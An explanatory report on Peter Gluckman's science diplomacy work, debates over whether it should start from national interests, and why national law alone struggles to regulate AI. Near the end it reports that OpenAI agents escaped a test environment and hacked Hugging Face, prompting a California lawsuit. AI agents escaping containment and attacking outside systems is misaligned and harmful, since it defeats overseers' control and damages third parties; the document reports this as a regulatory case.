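# Peter Gluckman on science diplomacy and the international governance of AI

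## Gluckman's roles and New Zealand's use of science in foreign policy

Sir Peter Gluckman, born in Auckland in 1949, is a paediatrician and biomedical scientist who since 2009 has worked mostly between science and government. He was the first Chief Science Advisor to the Prime Minister of New Zealand, represented the country abroad as its science envoy, and from October 2021 to October 2026 was president of the International Science Council (ISC), a non-governmental body in Paris whose members are scientific academies, unions and associations worldwide. In recent years he has argued, often with co-authors, that states and companies have become rivals over artificial intelligence (AI), that no country can regulate it through its own laws alone, and that scientists and diplomats must work on it together, starting from each country's own interests. Much of this position is easier to understand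 given his earlier job of getting a hearing for a country of under five million people.

### Posts and dates

Gluckman became Chief Science Advisor when the government created the post in 2009. He left on 30 June 2018, according to his office's release *Sir Peter Gluckman congratulates Professor Juliet Gerrard on her appointment* (2018). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also dates his term from 2009 to 2018. His main task was to get the government to use evidence in policymaking, while individual ministries provided most technical advice. He chaired a committee of the ministries' science advisers and also advised the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade.

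Sources give different dates for when Gluckman became a science envoy, a scientist who represents a country abroad on scientific matters in support of its foreign policy. In *Annual Report 2015-2016*, Gluckman (2016) told the prime minister that he had been the foreign ministry's Special Science Envoy since 2011. The International Science Council (2021), announcing his presidency, dated the role from 2012, and an essay he co-wrote in 2024 dates New Zealand's appointment of an envoy to 2009. His report to the prime minister is an official document and the closest in time to the appointment, so 2011 is the best date. The role ended in the second half of 2018. *Sir Peter Gluckman elected to International Science Council*, a release on the New Zealand news site Scoop, still called him the envoy in the week he handed over the adviser's post. *Science Diplomacy* (2018), a paper dated 1 November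 with Gluckman as lead author, lists the role among his former ones.

He also held two international posts that overlapped with these. In August 2014 he hosted a conference in Auckland for people who advise governments on science, the first global meeting of its kind. The International Network for Government Science Advice (INGSA) grew out of it, and he chaired the network until 2021. Members of the International Science Council (ISC) chose him as president-elect in 2018, and he took office in October 2021 for a three-year term but served five. On 21 October 2026, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier meets foreign representatives attending International Science Council meeting* (2026) still named him as president in its report of a meeting in Beijing with Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. Linthorst (2026), in *Robbert Dijkgraaf is het nieuwe gezicht van de internationale wetenschap*, reports that Dijkgraaf,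 a physicist and former Dutch education minister, took over from him at the same ISC congress. In June, the ISC's *Report of the ISC Nominations and Elections Committee to the ISC Members* (2026) had listed Dijkgraaf as president on the board that continues until 2028.

Gluckman also directs Koi Tū: The Centre for Informed Futures, a think tank at the University of Auckland. Its deputy director, Hema Sridhar, joined the government's committee of science advisers around 2017 as Defence Chief Scientist and has since written about AI with Gluckman. Koi Tū's *Sir Peter Gluckman welcomes new Chief Science Advisor* reports that Gluckman has been appointed to the prime minister's advisory council on science and technology.

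### Science diplomacy and its two tracks

Science diplomacy is the use of science in relations between states, whether to serve one country's interests or to deal with problems that countries share. Examples include a physicist taking part in nuclear negotiations and a joint polar expedition that keeps two estranged governments in contact. Diplomats call official dealings between governments track 1. Track 2 is informal dialogue between people who do not speak for a government, such as scientists.

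Gluckman wrote the 2024 essay *Science Diplomacy and the Rise of Technopoles*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, with Vaughan Turekian, an executive at the US National Academies who had also been a government science adviser. It gives examples of both tracks. Under Barack Obama, the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, and the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, Ali Salehi, dealt with each other as officials, and the essay credits their scientific and professional relationship with easing the way to an agreement. The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 began on track 2, led by scientists, and the Antarctic Treaty followed. Sometimes one track starts a project and the other carries it out. For example, when the Obama administration sought a rapprochement with Cuba, the US National Academy of Sciences helped to mediate. Turekian and Gluckman therefore reject the view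 that track 2 is merely a spillover from scientific cooperation.

The Geophysical Year is the field's favourite success, but such successes are rare. Dijkgraaf called it the gold medal of science diplomacy in his interview with Linthorst, and conceded that such things may not happen often.

### The case for small countries

Discussion of science diplomacy around 2010 centred on large powers such as the United States and Britain. In *How a Small Country Can Use Science Diplomacy*, Gluckman, Goldson and Beedle (2012) argued that small advanced countries have at least as much use for it. All three worked in the Chief Science Advisor's office, Stephen Goldson as strategy adviser and Alan Beedle as chief of staff. Their examples are therefore participants' accounts of what their own government had done.

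The paper's argument starts from the gap between small countries' economic weight and their international representation. About twenty industrialised countries have fewer than 20 million people each, and in 2012 their combined economic output exceeded China's. Yet only those in the European Union had their views represented in the G20, the forum of the largest economies, or in the Carnegie Group, which the paper describes as arguably the most important meeting of senior science policy-makers. The comparison with China overstates the twenty countries' bargaining power, since they do not negotiate as a bloc, but the gap still explains why New Zealand's government would look for another way to be heard.

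Science was a plausible candidate for two reasons. New Zealand produces more research than its size would suggest in agriculture, biosecurity and biomedicine, so it has something to offer partners. It also needs foreign partners because it cannot afford to do research in every field and lacks the capital markets and marketing skills to bring many inventions to market alone. Gluckman and colleagues cite a survey of the country's universities and research institutions that found active research links with more than fifty less developed countries, none of which had a resident New Zealand diplomat. Scientists were perhaps the most visible New Zealanders there.

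**Antarctica.** In the 1980s New Zealand banned nuclear weapons and nuclear power. The ban in effect kept out the US Navy, whose fleet included nuclear-powered ships, and the United States suspended its security commitments to New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty. For two decades officials avoided the word "ally". Antarctic research continued throughout the dispute, and US military personnel stayed in Christchurch, where a joint logistics centre supplies the American McMurdo Station and New Zealand's Scott Base, three kilometres apart. Gluckman and colleagues say science was a very effective diplomatic tool in this case and laid a basis for rebuilding trust.

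Scientific cooperation clearly survived the quarrel, but it is less clear that it helped end it. The cooperation went on for some twenty years while the quarrel continued, and both countries had practical reasons to keep their neighbouring bases supplied despite it. New Zealand also sent troops to Afghanistan and Iraq before relations recovered. The paper mentions the troops but does not try to separate their effect from that of the science.

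**Farm emissions.** In the second example, New Zealand set the agenda. Around the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, it launched the Global Research Alliance on Agricultural Greenhouse Gases to find ways of growing more food without increasing emissions. Its motive was domestic, since about half of the country's emissions come from farming and its electricity was already mostly renewable. In 2012 the alliance had 33 member countries, including all the large economies, and its secretariat was in New Zealand. It first reviewed existing research and then divided the work. Japan and Uruguay led on paddy rice, the Netherlands and New Zealand on livestock, and the United States and Brazil on croplands. Two further groups worked across these areas, one on soil carbon and nitrogen and the other on measurement. New Zealand funded research on emissions from pastoral farming, which mattered most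 to it. By June 2015 the alliance had 47 members, according to *Small countries, strong voices*, a report by The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS) on a lecture Gluckman gave in Trieste.

So a small state can found an international research programme and get large states to help run it. The 2012 account describes the programme's membership and structure but doesn't report whether it reduced emissions. Joining also required little of members, who agreed to coordinate research but didn't have to give up any commercial advantage.

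Australia had kept out New Zealand apples on biosecurity grounds for about eighty years when the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled in New Zealand's favour. The WTO agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures lets a country restrict imports to protect human, animal or plant health, but only as far as necessary and only with scientific evidence. The quality of the two countries' evidence therefore mattered more than their size.

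This is the clearest success of the three, but besides science it depended on both governments having already accepted a treaty that judged such disputes on evidence and a body that could rule on them. Gluckman and colleagues acknowledge that the same arguments can be used against New Zealand. The country was itself debating limits on imported honey and pig products, and they describe how hard it is to tell a real biosecurity risk from protectionism.

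### What the envoy did

Gluckman's job as envoy was to promote New Zealand's interests internationally through science and to assist the foreign ministry, according to the terms of reference he attached to his 2016 report. In practice, he spent much of the time building groups in which a small country could take part.

The first was the Small Advanced Economies Initiative. In 2010 Gluckman and a Danish counterpart concluded that science policies designed for big countries did not suit small ones, which have small home markets for new products and less money to spread across fields. Gluckman took the idea to the prime minister. Reports from Gluckman's office give both 2011 and 2012 as the start of the initiative. Its members were Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Israel, New Zealand and Singapore, and Switzerland joined at its own request in 2015–16. Officials met twice a year, once at senior level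 and once on technical questions, and Gluckman's office ran the secretariat. Their list of questions included how small states should deal with superpowers, how to stop the value of publicly funded research from leaking to larger markets, and what technology would do to employment, all of which bear directly on his later writing about AI. His office's *Annual Report 2016* (2018) describes a meeting in Geneva in April 2017 on what an almost entirely digital economy would mean for small countries.

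The other group, the Foreign Ministries Science and Technology Advice Network, was for science advisers in foreign ministries. S4D4C's *Global Networks*, part of a European training course in science diplomacy, traces it to a meeting in February 2016 at the US National Academy of Sciences in Washington. The American adviser convened the meeting, and the advisers of Japan, New Zealand and Britain attended, together with diplomats from twelve other countries, among them Ghana, Poland, Senegal and Vietnam. The network's members compare how they work, encourage other ministries to appoint advisers and coordinate some of their activities. Gluckman chaired its first global workshop in October 2016, at a research institute near Vienna, and then took over from the United States as the network's chair. INGSA, which he also chaired, became its host.

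Neither group could bind its members to anything, and INGSA calls the advisers' network an informal community of practice. Most of what Gluckman reported to the prime minister was meetings held, members gained and advice that other governments had asked for. Bilateral work produced more concrete results. Talks that his office joined in 2016 led to a science and technology agreement with Australia in early 2017, and the office brokered a partnership in which New Zealand and European data scientists would build and test models for social policy. The operation was very small. In 2015–16 the University of Auckland released Gluckman for 70 per cent of his time, and the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff supported the small-economies work and related partnerships.

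### A cooler view in 2026

Gluckman and Sridhar returned to this history in a chapter of *Against the Tide* (2026), a book on New Zealand in world affairs edited by Hamish McDougall, Serena Kelly and Mathew Doidge. Koi Tū summarised the chapter in *Science diplomacy vital to New Zealand's future*. Gluckman and Sridhar again count Antarctica and the use of evidence against trade barriers among the successes, and add the founding of the New Zealand Space Agency and the response to the pandemic. But they now say that the successes were often ad hoc. They find that, compared with other small advanced economies, New Zealand has little scientific and technological expertise inside its diplomatic service and too little coordination between science, foreign policy, trade and industry. They want the country to rebuild its capability, choose its partnerships more strategically and make more use of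 experts and envoys.

This is partly self-criticism by Gluckman, which makes it more credible than the success stories. His own reports support it. In 2010 he announced that he and the head of the foreign ministry would jointly chair a committee to coordinate New Zealand's scientific relations with other countries. By 2017 he was chairing a "re-established" committee for the same purpose, so the first had evidently lapsed while he was still in office. An arrangement that depends so heavily on one energetic adviser is liable to weaken when he leaves.

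Gluckman and Sridhar also say that New Zealand cannot develop or control every advanced technology it will need, and that it will depend on other countries for knowledge, infrastructure, investment and skilled people in AI, quantum technologies and biotechnology. The earlier cases offer limited guidance on AI. In Antarctica, in the farm-emissions alliance and at the WTO, New Zealand dealt with governments that could grant what it wanted. Private companies build and sell the leading AI systems, so a foreign ministry that wants access to them, or some say over their use, has to deal with firms as well as states. Science advisers in foreign ministries have begun to discuss this. According to INGSA's *Join FMSTAN and EU Network* (2025), Denmark's tech ambassador, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, spoke about the growing influence of companies in world affairs when the advisers' network met in Copenhagen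 in December 2025, with participants from more than 30 countries.

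## Should science diplomacy start from national interests?

Gluckman has argued in joint texts since 2017 that science diplomacy should start from national interests. That year, he and three people who had advised the American, British and Japanese foreign ministries on science proposed sorting science diplomacy by what a country wants from it. In April 2026, he wrote in an essay of his own on the European Research Council's website that science diplomacy "must in general start with a focus on national interests", even when its goals are regional or global, and that it will probably fail if it doesn't.

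That sentence combines a description with a recommendation. It says that governments pay for scientific cooperation, and stick to it, only when they expect to benefit, and that people who want countries to work on a shared problem should begin by asking what each country stands to gain. The description is hard to argue with, but his critics mostly doubt that the recommendation follows from it.

### Sorting by motive

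Gluckman and his colleagues were trying to replace a classification that the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had published in 2010, after a joint meeting the year before. It has three categories:

- **Science in diplomacy:** scientific advice informs foreign policy.
- **Diplomacy for science:** diplomats help scientists to cooperate across borders, for instance by negotiating a shared facility.
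- **Science for diplomacy:** scientific cooperation improves relations between countries.

In *Science diplomacy: A pragmatic perspective from the inside* (2017), Gluckman, Turekian, Robin Grimes and Teruo Kishi argued that the scheme was of limited use to a ministry, using climate change as their example. Diplomats set up and sustained the process around the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, which is diplomacy for science. Scientists from many countries made agreements easier to reach by working out how the climate system behaves, which is science for diplomacy. Scientific measurements will show whether countries keep to those agreements, which is science in diplomacy. Because climate change work falls under all three headings, an official cannot use them to decide which department should lead or pay. The Royal Society and the AAAS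 have since given the IPCC as an example of science in diplomacy, so specialists classify the same body differently.

Gluckman and his co-authors found no obvious place in the scheme for the governance of Antarctica, science in foreign aid or the use of evidence in trade disputes. New Zealand's own successes included its work on Antarctica and trade.

Their replacement asks why a country would spend money on the activity:

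- **National needs.** A country may want influence, security, trade or technical capacity. When New Zealand had a suspected Ebola case in 2014, it turned to Australia for expertise and testing.
- **Cross-border interests.** Neighbours share rivers, fish stocks and ecosystems. Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo manage the habitat of the mountain gorilla through joint scientific plans, and the gorillas bring in tourists.
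- **Global needs.** These include climate change, the loss of species and the places that no state controls, such as the high seas.

This scheme works well for projects that countries join for different reasons. South Africa invested in the Square Kilometre Array, an international radio telescope, mainly to support national development, while New Zealand mostly wanted to help its information technology industry. But the scheme's categories also overlap, since technical standards and disaster management appear under both national needs and cross-border interests.

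A more serious difficulty is the paper's condition, applied to all three categories, that any investment must be seen to advance the national interest "directly or indirectly". If indirect benefits count, almost anything a government has paid for will qualify. The condition is more useful as advice about procedure. Member states decide what the United Nations does, and they usually vote through their foreign ministries. But the UN's scientific advice comes mostly from its own staff and committees, with little connection to the advice that governments get at home. A delegate can therefore vote on a scientific question without having heard from any scientist in their own country. Gluckman and his co-authors wanted national advisers to connect the two, and criticised an earlier scientific advisory board of the UN secretary-general for not reaching out to them.

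The Royal Society and the AAAS, which produced the 2010 classification, have since dropped it. In their joint report, *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), they acknowledge that people confused the three similar names and that many activities fit more than one. They mention the proposal to sort by national, cross-border and global needs, but adopt a simpler division into "science impacting diplomacy" and "diplomacy impacting science". The main advantage of this division is that it covers harm. Sanctions that cut a laboratory off from equipment are a case of diplomacy affecting science, but the 2010 scheme dealt mostly with cooperation and had no category for them. The new division doesn't explain why a ministry should act, which was the question the four advisers had wanted to answer. The two organisations do agree with the advisers on the underlying point, and call science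 diplomacy a tool for pursuing the objectives of a nation or organisation, whether or not others approve of those objectives.

### Kyoto and national priorities

By 2024 Gluckman and Turekian were less sure that the categories were compatible. In their essay on technopoles in Issues in Science and Technology, they ask whether science diplomacy exists to promote a country's economic and security interests or also to advance global aims such as preventing pandemics, and whether it can do both. They see an unresolved tension between these purposes, and note that even friendly countries now put the security of their research ahead of common interests such as cutting carbon emissions.

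Their main evidence is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries. Critics said it used an international agreement to drive domestic policy. That worked to some extent in some countries, but the United States had no political consensus for acting on climate change and never ratified the treaty after signing it. Turekian and Gluckman conclude that when negotiators build agreement abroad but not at home, "national priorities inevitably carry the day".

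This is a persuasive account of what happened to Kyoto in the United States, but it doesn't show that a treaty built on national priorities would have done better. The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a partial test of that approach, because each country writes its own target. The United States has still left the agreement twice. In November 2026 the UN climate summit in Antalya ended without an agreed text because countries could not settle their differences over fossil fuels, according to The Brussels Times' *Marathon climate summit officially ends in stalemate* (2026). It was the first such failure in 17 years. The delegations pursued their national interests, but those interests conflicted, and starting from them did not produce a deal.

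The essay also contains evidence against starting from national interests. Turekian and Gluckman credit the global scientific community with first drawing attention to climate change. The International Science Council's predecessor co-sponsored a conference in Villach, Austria, that led to demands for political action and then to the UN's framework convention on climate change. Scientists working across borders brought the issue to governments, and national interests then largely decided what governments did about it. Starting from national interests is therefore better advice for deciding how to respond to a problem than for getting governments to notice it.

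### Science as something to trade

Gluckman and Turekian went further in their next joint text, *Rewiring science diplomacy*, an editorial published in *Science* in August 2025. It argues that science diplomacy must develop a transactional mode to stay relevant as rivalries sharpen and countries come to see science and technology as strategic assets. In this mode, cooperation is a deal that must bring each country a near-term benefit. *A new framework for science diplomacy*, a post on the blog Living on the Real World, quotes the editorial's central passages, in which science becomes "a currency of negotiation" and agreements depend on what each side gets.

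In the editorial, Gluckman and Turekian set out three modes of science diplomacy and want diplomats to combine them. The aspirational mode builds empathy and long-term trust, the pragmatic mode strengthens institutions and solves shared problems, and the transactional mode delivers quick results that fit national strategy. They also acknowledge risks in the transactional mode, which Scimex's *Science diplomacy needs to be more business-like, experts say* summarises as feeding nationalism and putting quick rewards ahead of fundamental science. They still think this mode is a logical response to the way the world now works, and believe careful management can keep it compatible with trust.

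Deals make sense between countries that do not trust each other because they don't require shared values. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Science Diplomacy in a Fractured World*, a set of replies to the 2024 essay, an adjunct professor at Georgetown University gave the example of Uganda, which works with Russia on infectious diseases in East Africa. If the United States chose its partners by their values or alliances, it would have trouble deciding whether Uganda was still a like-minded partner. It would not have to decide if it only wanted a fair exchange of data on an outbreak.

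The argument is weakest where the transactional and aspirational modes conflict. Suppose two countries run a joint research programme and one stops benefiting. On transactional grounds it should leave, but on aspirational grounds it should stay, because countries earn trust by staying when they have nothing to gain. The editorial calls for careful management but, as Living on the Real World points out, does not explain what that would involve. Fundamental research is especially vulnerable because its benefits come late and nobody can predict who will get them, so it will usually fail a test of near-term national benefit.

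### Old interests and new deals

Two letters to *Science* disputed the editorial's account of the past. *Science diplomacy is a tool, not a currency* rejects the suggestion that advancing the national interest is a new feature of science diplomacy. The history supports the letter, since even the hopeful phase around 2009 had a national purpose. According to the 2017 paper, the subtext of the Royal Society and AAAS meeting was the use of science to ease tensions between Western and Muslim-majority countries after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The co-chairs of the European Union Science Diplomacy Alliance similarly observe in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the idea of science diplomacy as peace-building suited the Obama administration's foreign policy very well.

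Gluckman has little reason to object to starting from national interests. He had been writing about New Zealand's interests since 2012, and in his 2026 essay he says that states' security and economic interests drive much of modern science, which has become stark but is not new. The new element in the editorial is the short time in which a partnership must produce benefits.

*Strategic foundations of science diplomacy*, the other letter, is more critical on this point. It warns that calling earlier efforts merely "aspirational" underrates their strategic value, and that too much emphasis on deals could undermine the foundations of international cooperation. A particle accelerator or a long climate record takes decades, and a country will put money into one only if it expects its partners to stay. A partner that treats every project as a bargaining chip gives the others a reason to hold back.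 This kind of trust is also a national asset, though it doesn't appear in the accounts for any one deal. The editorial's answer is that the modes can reinforce one another. That may be true, but it remains a hope until someone shows how a government can bargain with its scientific ties and still convince partners that those ties are secure.

The co-chairs of the European alliance criticized the 2024 essay on different grounds. They deny that there are two purposes to reconcile, and call national and common interests "two sides of the same coin". Their most useful observation, in a reply in Issues in Science and Technology, is that a country's interests depend on how it perceives global problems and how far it trusts science. If so, the interests that diplomacy starts from can change. If scientists help convince a government that its coastline will flood, it gains an interest in climate policy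 that it did not think it had. Gluckman himself said in 2026 that the task is to persuade governments that cooperation serves them, which leaves room for such changes.

But the image of the coin understates the conflicts. In the same set of replies, a programme officer at the US National Academies describes how scientists from Africa and Asia face delays, high costs and refusals when they apply for visas to attend meetings and work with colleagues abroad. Governments defend the visa rules on grounds of security and immigration control. Here, pursuing one national interest directly harms scientific cooperation, and reframing the two as compatible doesn't remove the conflict.

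### Working without the government's blessing

A former editor-in-chief of the journal *Science & Diplomacy* accepts that national priorities prevail when governments conduct the diplomacy, but not that scientists outside government must follow them. Gluckman and Turekian had written that science diplomacy loses its influence when it becomes "disconnected from" security and economic priorities. Also writing in Issues in Science and Technology, he says he would prefer "unaware of" for non-governmental bodies, which means their scientists should know their government's priorities but need not share them.

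His reason is that governments change. Informal dialogue that no government encourages can keep people and ideas ready until the politics change and officials need them, and some of the most powerful initiatives began that way. Governments can also withdraw their support. He lists nuclear arms control, American support for the Paris Agreement and the nuclear agreement with Iran as initiatives that governments adopted and then reversed or set back. Gluckman and Turekian count the Iran agreement as a success, yet the rapport between Moniz and Salehi could not stop a later American president from abandoning it. The former editor mentions informal talks on AI between China and the West as one of the dialogues now going on without overt official support.

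Gluckman agrees with much of this. In *Scientists and scientific organizations need to play a greater role* (2022), he argued that scientists have important informal diplomatic roles beyond the official processes, and the ISC tries to fill them. The disagreement is over what such bodies should do when their government is hostile to the subject. Starting from national interests suggests looking for a version of the project that the government can accept. The former editor would carry on regardless and wait. Waiting does little harm if the work consists of conversations, but is a poor plan for anything that needs public money or has a deadline.

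### Antarctica and CERN

All these objections concern whether tying scientific cooperation to national interests makes it last or ends it once those interests shift. Cooperation in Antarctica and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has lasted for about seventy years and has come under strain in both places.

Scientists prepared the way for the Antarctic Treaty with the International Geophysical Year, but national interests shaped its terms. Of the twelve governments that signed it in 1959, seven claimed territory in Antarctica, while the United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims. The treaty left every government's legal position as it was and reserved the continent for peaceful purposes, above all research. (The 2017 paper also dates the rejection of resource extraction to 1959, but the ban on mining came with a protocol signed in 1991.) The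 treaty has proved durable. Britain and Argentina, whose claims overlap, both stayed in it while they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

It has held less well where there is money to be made now. A separate commission regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean and can act only by consensus. Heilprin (2026) reports in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* that the commission's members left their October 2026 meeting in Hobart, Tasmania, without new marine reserves or revised rules for krill fishing, while pressure to expand the catch was growing. Heath (2026) writes in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* that the commission had again failed to agree on protection for the western Antarctic Peninsula, despite strong leadership from many members. The 2017 paper describes Antarctica as governed in practice by scientific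 committees working with diplomats, but on fishing, at least, a government that objects can overrule the scientists.

The wider treaty system can still change in small ways, such as becoming more open, which requires much less sacrifice from its members than giving up krill. Walters (2026) reports in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* that the system published the minutes of its annual meeting unusually early, in June 2026, after Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea had pushed for more openness.

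Two American professors, one at Rutgers University and the other an emeritus at Case Western Reserve, argue in Issues in Science and Technology that science and diplomacy are irreconcilable. They say that science does best without the political constraints that diplomats have to handle, and that political considerations tend to take priority when the two are combined. Building on the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, they propose an international commons for science and technology at some distance from national goals. Their model is CERN, which brought together countries that had recently been at war, in a field that many people expected to have military uses, and is still thriving.

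Yet CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russian scientists lost their place in its programmes. The Royal Society concludes from this and similar breaks that nobody can assume such facilities "rise above geopolitics". Defenders of the commons could reply that science therefore needs more independence. But member governments fund CERN and their delegates sit on its governing council, and it is hard to see who else would pay for a laboratory of that size. The professors' argument is stronger for CERN's member states, which have kept the laboratory together. Russia was never a member.

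Russia remains a full member of the international partnership building the ITER fusion reactor in France, despite the European Union's sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). The project relies on Russian expertise and technology. This supports Gluckman, since a concrete interest preserved a partnership that goodwill alone would probably not have saved. But such an interest can change. Fusion is becoming a strategic priority for the EU, and Brussels now seems to see its reliance on Russia as a problem as well as a reason to continue the partnership.

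In these cases, cooperation lasted longest where governments had bound themselves by treaty and would have lost a good deal by leaving. They signed out of national interest but stayed to avoid those losses when relations soured. Transactional agreements, which depend on near-term benefit, are the easiest to leave.

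## Why Gluckman thinks national regulation of AI is not enough

Gluckman bases his case for working on AI across borders on the limits of domestic law. In his April 2026 essay for the European Research Council, he groups AI with communication technologies, quantum technologies and synthetic biology as new issues of the global commons, which no single state controls and many depend on. He writes that many of these technologies or their uses are "not practically regulatable within national boundaries". He doesn't single out AI, and "practically" allows for national laws that work up to a point. He doesn't argue for the claim in the essay, but he and his co-authors had made most of the argument in texts going back to 2017.

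### How companies came to govern the internet

The World Wide Web began at CERN as a tool for scientists. Gluckman and his co-authors wrote in their 2017 paper that science at first held a "pseudo-governing role over cyberspace", which platform companies had since largely taken over. They discussed the internet, Antarctica, the oceans and outer space as ungoverned spaces, and expected diplomats and scientists to become more involved in governing the internet.

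The comparison is loose, because every server is in some country and engineers' associations still set the protocols that carry internet traffic. The companies instead gained control over what people do online, which most governments care about more than the protocols.

In the 2018 paper from a meeting of foreign ministry advisers in Talloires, France, Gluckman and his co-authors observed that societies have mostly accepted or rejected new digital technologies through the market, but have judged life-science technologies, such as genetic modification, through democratic debate and regulation. A firm with a new digital service could therefore launch it first and argue with regulators later. Their examples were Uber, Airbnb and online pornography, all of which had weakened countries' ability to regulate activities on their own territory. They asked whether states would stay so passive.

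AI has mostly followed the same route as other digital technologies. In his July 2026 article *Modern science*, Gluckman writes that private companies are developing AI platforms in a "rather unconstrained manner" and faster than society is comfortable with. In his 2025 address *Science Diplomacy and the Global State of Affairs*, he said that some companies now have as much global influence as many states, or more, and that their power and the pace of change have outstripped national governments' ability to regulate.

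Countries that work together may be able to match a company's power, but they will not act faster, because treaties usually take longer to agree on than national laws.

In a 2024 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Turekian and Gluckman gave two examples of companies defying states. One was Telegram, a messaging service whose chief executive was arrested in Paris in August 2024. They attributed the arrest to social media companies' slowness to comply with EU rules. The other was Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. They wrote that Musk overrode American interests in the war in Ukraine.

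Telegram and Starlink were both within reach of the law. Police in one country detained the head of Telegram, which has users all over the world. Starlink is the better example of a company rivalling a state, because it controlled a service that an army at war depended on. But it is an American company, subject to American law. If the US government could not make Starlink do what it wanted, that was more likely because it needed the service than because it lacked legal authority.

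### Technopoles and computing power

Turekian and Gluckman also see rivalry between states as a source of the difficulty. They observe that distinct approaches to technology and innovation now define the world's major powers as much as ideology does, and they call these powers technopoles. Their main example is China, which has moved from actively promoting global scientific collaboration towards self-reliance. Koi Tū's web summary of the essay uses "technopoles" in a different but common sense, to mean innovation hubs that bring together researchers, businesses and policymakers.

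Technopoles make AI harder to regulate because their rules may conflict. In his July article, Gluckman says the major technopoles have quite different political and practical views of data, which developers need to train AI models. A country that wants to do research with two of them may find that one requires it to share data that the other forbids it to release. He thinks countries can reconcile open use of data with control over their own data, but says a way to manage technologies that cross borders "remains elusive".

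In the July article, Gluckman also warns that limited access to computing power may restrict technological sovereignty, a country's ability to develop or control the technologies it depends on. He adds that it may put some kinds of science out of reach for small nations and the global south. He calls for strategies to reduce this risk but doesn't propose any.

A country can have an excellent AI law and still be unable to run a large model, so a shortage of computers isn't a failure of regulation. But it does reduce a government's leverage over foreign AI companies. If the country's universities and hospitals rely on a foreign company's models, banning that company would mostly hurt those institutions. Governments also cause some of the shortage. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced American AI chips, and according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports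 amid US rivalry* (2026), these controls have so far helped to keep American developers ahead.

### What large jurisdictions can do

The opposing argument is that a government with a large market can regulate foreign companies by making compliance a condition of entry. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Many firms find it simpler to follow one set of rules everywhere. Turekian and Gluckman say that the GDPR has influence well beyond Europe, and present it as an example of regional science diplomacy. But the EU passed it as binding law without asking anyone else's consent, so it supports the opposing argument at least as well as it supports theirs.

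The EU has tried to repeat this with its AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The general-purpose rules cover OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, both American, as well as the models of the French company Mistral. Most of the Act's rules took effect on 2 August 2026, and enforcement began the same day, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

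But the EU had amended the Act a few months earlier and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready and setting up supervision in the member states had proved difficult. The rules for a list of sensitive uses now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and have only given the EU more time.

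The EU had jurisdiction over the companies in this case but chose to wait, partly because it was unprepared. Raposo also notes that the amendment was discussed in terms of cutting burdens and protecting Europe's competitiveness. This supports Gluckman's argument better than his own examples do. A jurisdiction that fears falling behind its rivals may loosen rules it has full power to enforce, and it cannot remove that fear by legislating on its own.

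**China's draft export controls.** On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government functions. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out, although the consultation ran until 15 November.

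The draft covers models that a company installs abroad if they contain restricted technology. It exempts access through websites, apps and the programming interfaces that let other software send requests to a model. A firm in Auckland could therefore keep using a model that runs on a server in China.

Governments can still control online services despite this exemption. A model that people use through a website stays on the company's machines, so the company can turn users away, and a government with authority over the company can order it to do so. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Beijing has presumably left online access open because Chinese developers are winning customers abroad.

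The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and this exemption is better evidence for Gluckman's view. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and run the model privately, and no government can recall the copies.

California is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to try to control how the company develops and tests its models before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI was using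 a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which legislators did not write for AI. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman told her that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards.

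If Bonta wins, a court in one American state will change how a company tests models that people use all over the world. But he sued four months after the attack, and he can ask for this much only because OpenAI is based in San Francisco. New Zealand's government would be very unlikely to get a court order to reorganise a Californian laboratory.

### Unable, or only incomplete?

All three cases suggest that national law can reach only part of AI. Governments can act against a developer on their own territory, set conditions for selling in their market and control services that run on a company's servers. They have little power over published model weights, or over a developer in another country that does no business in theirs. An attack by AI agents can start in such a country and do damage anywhere.

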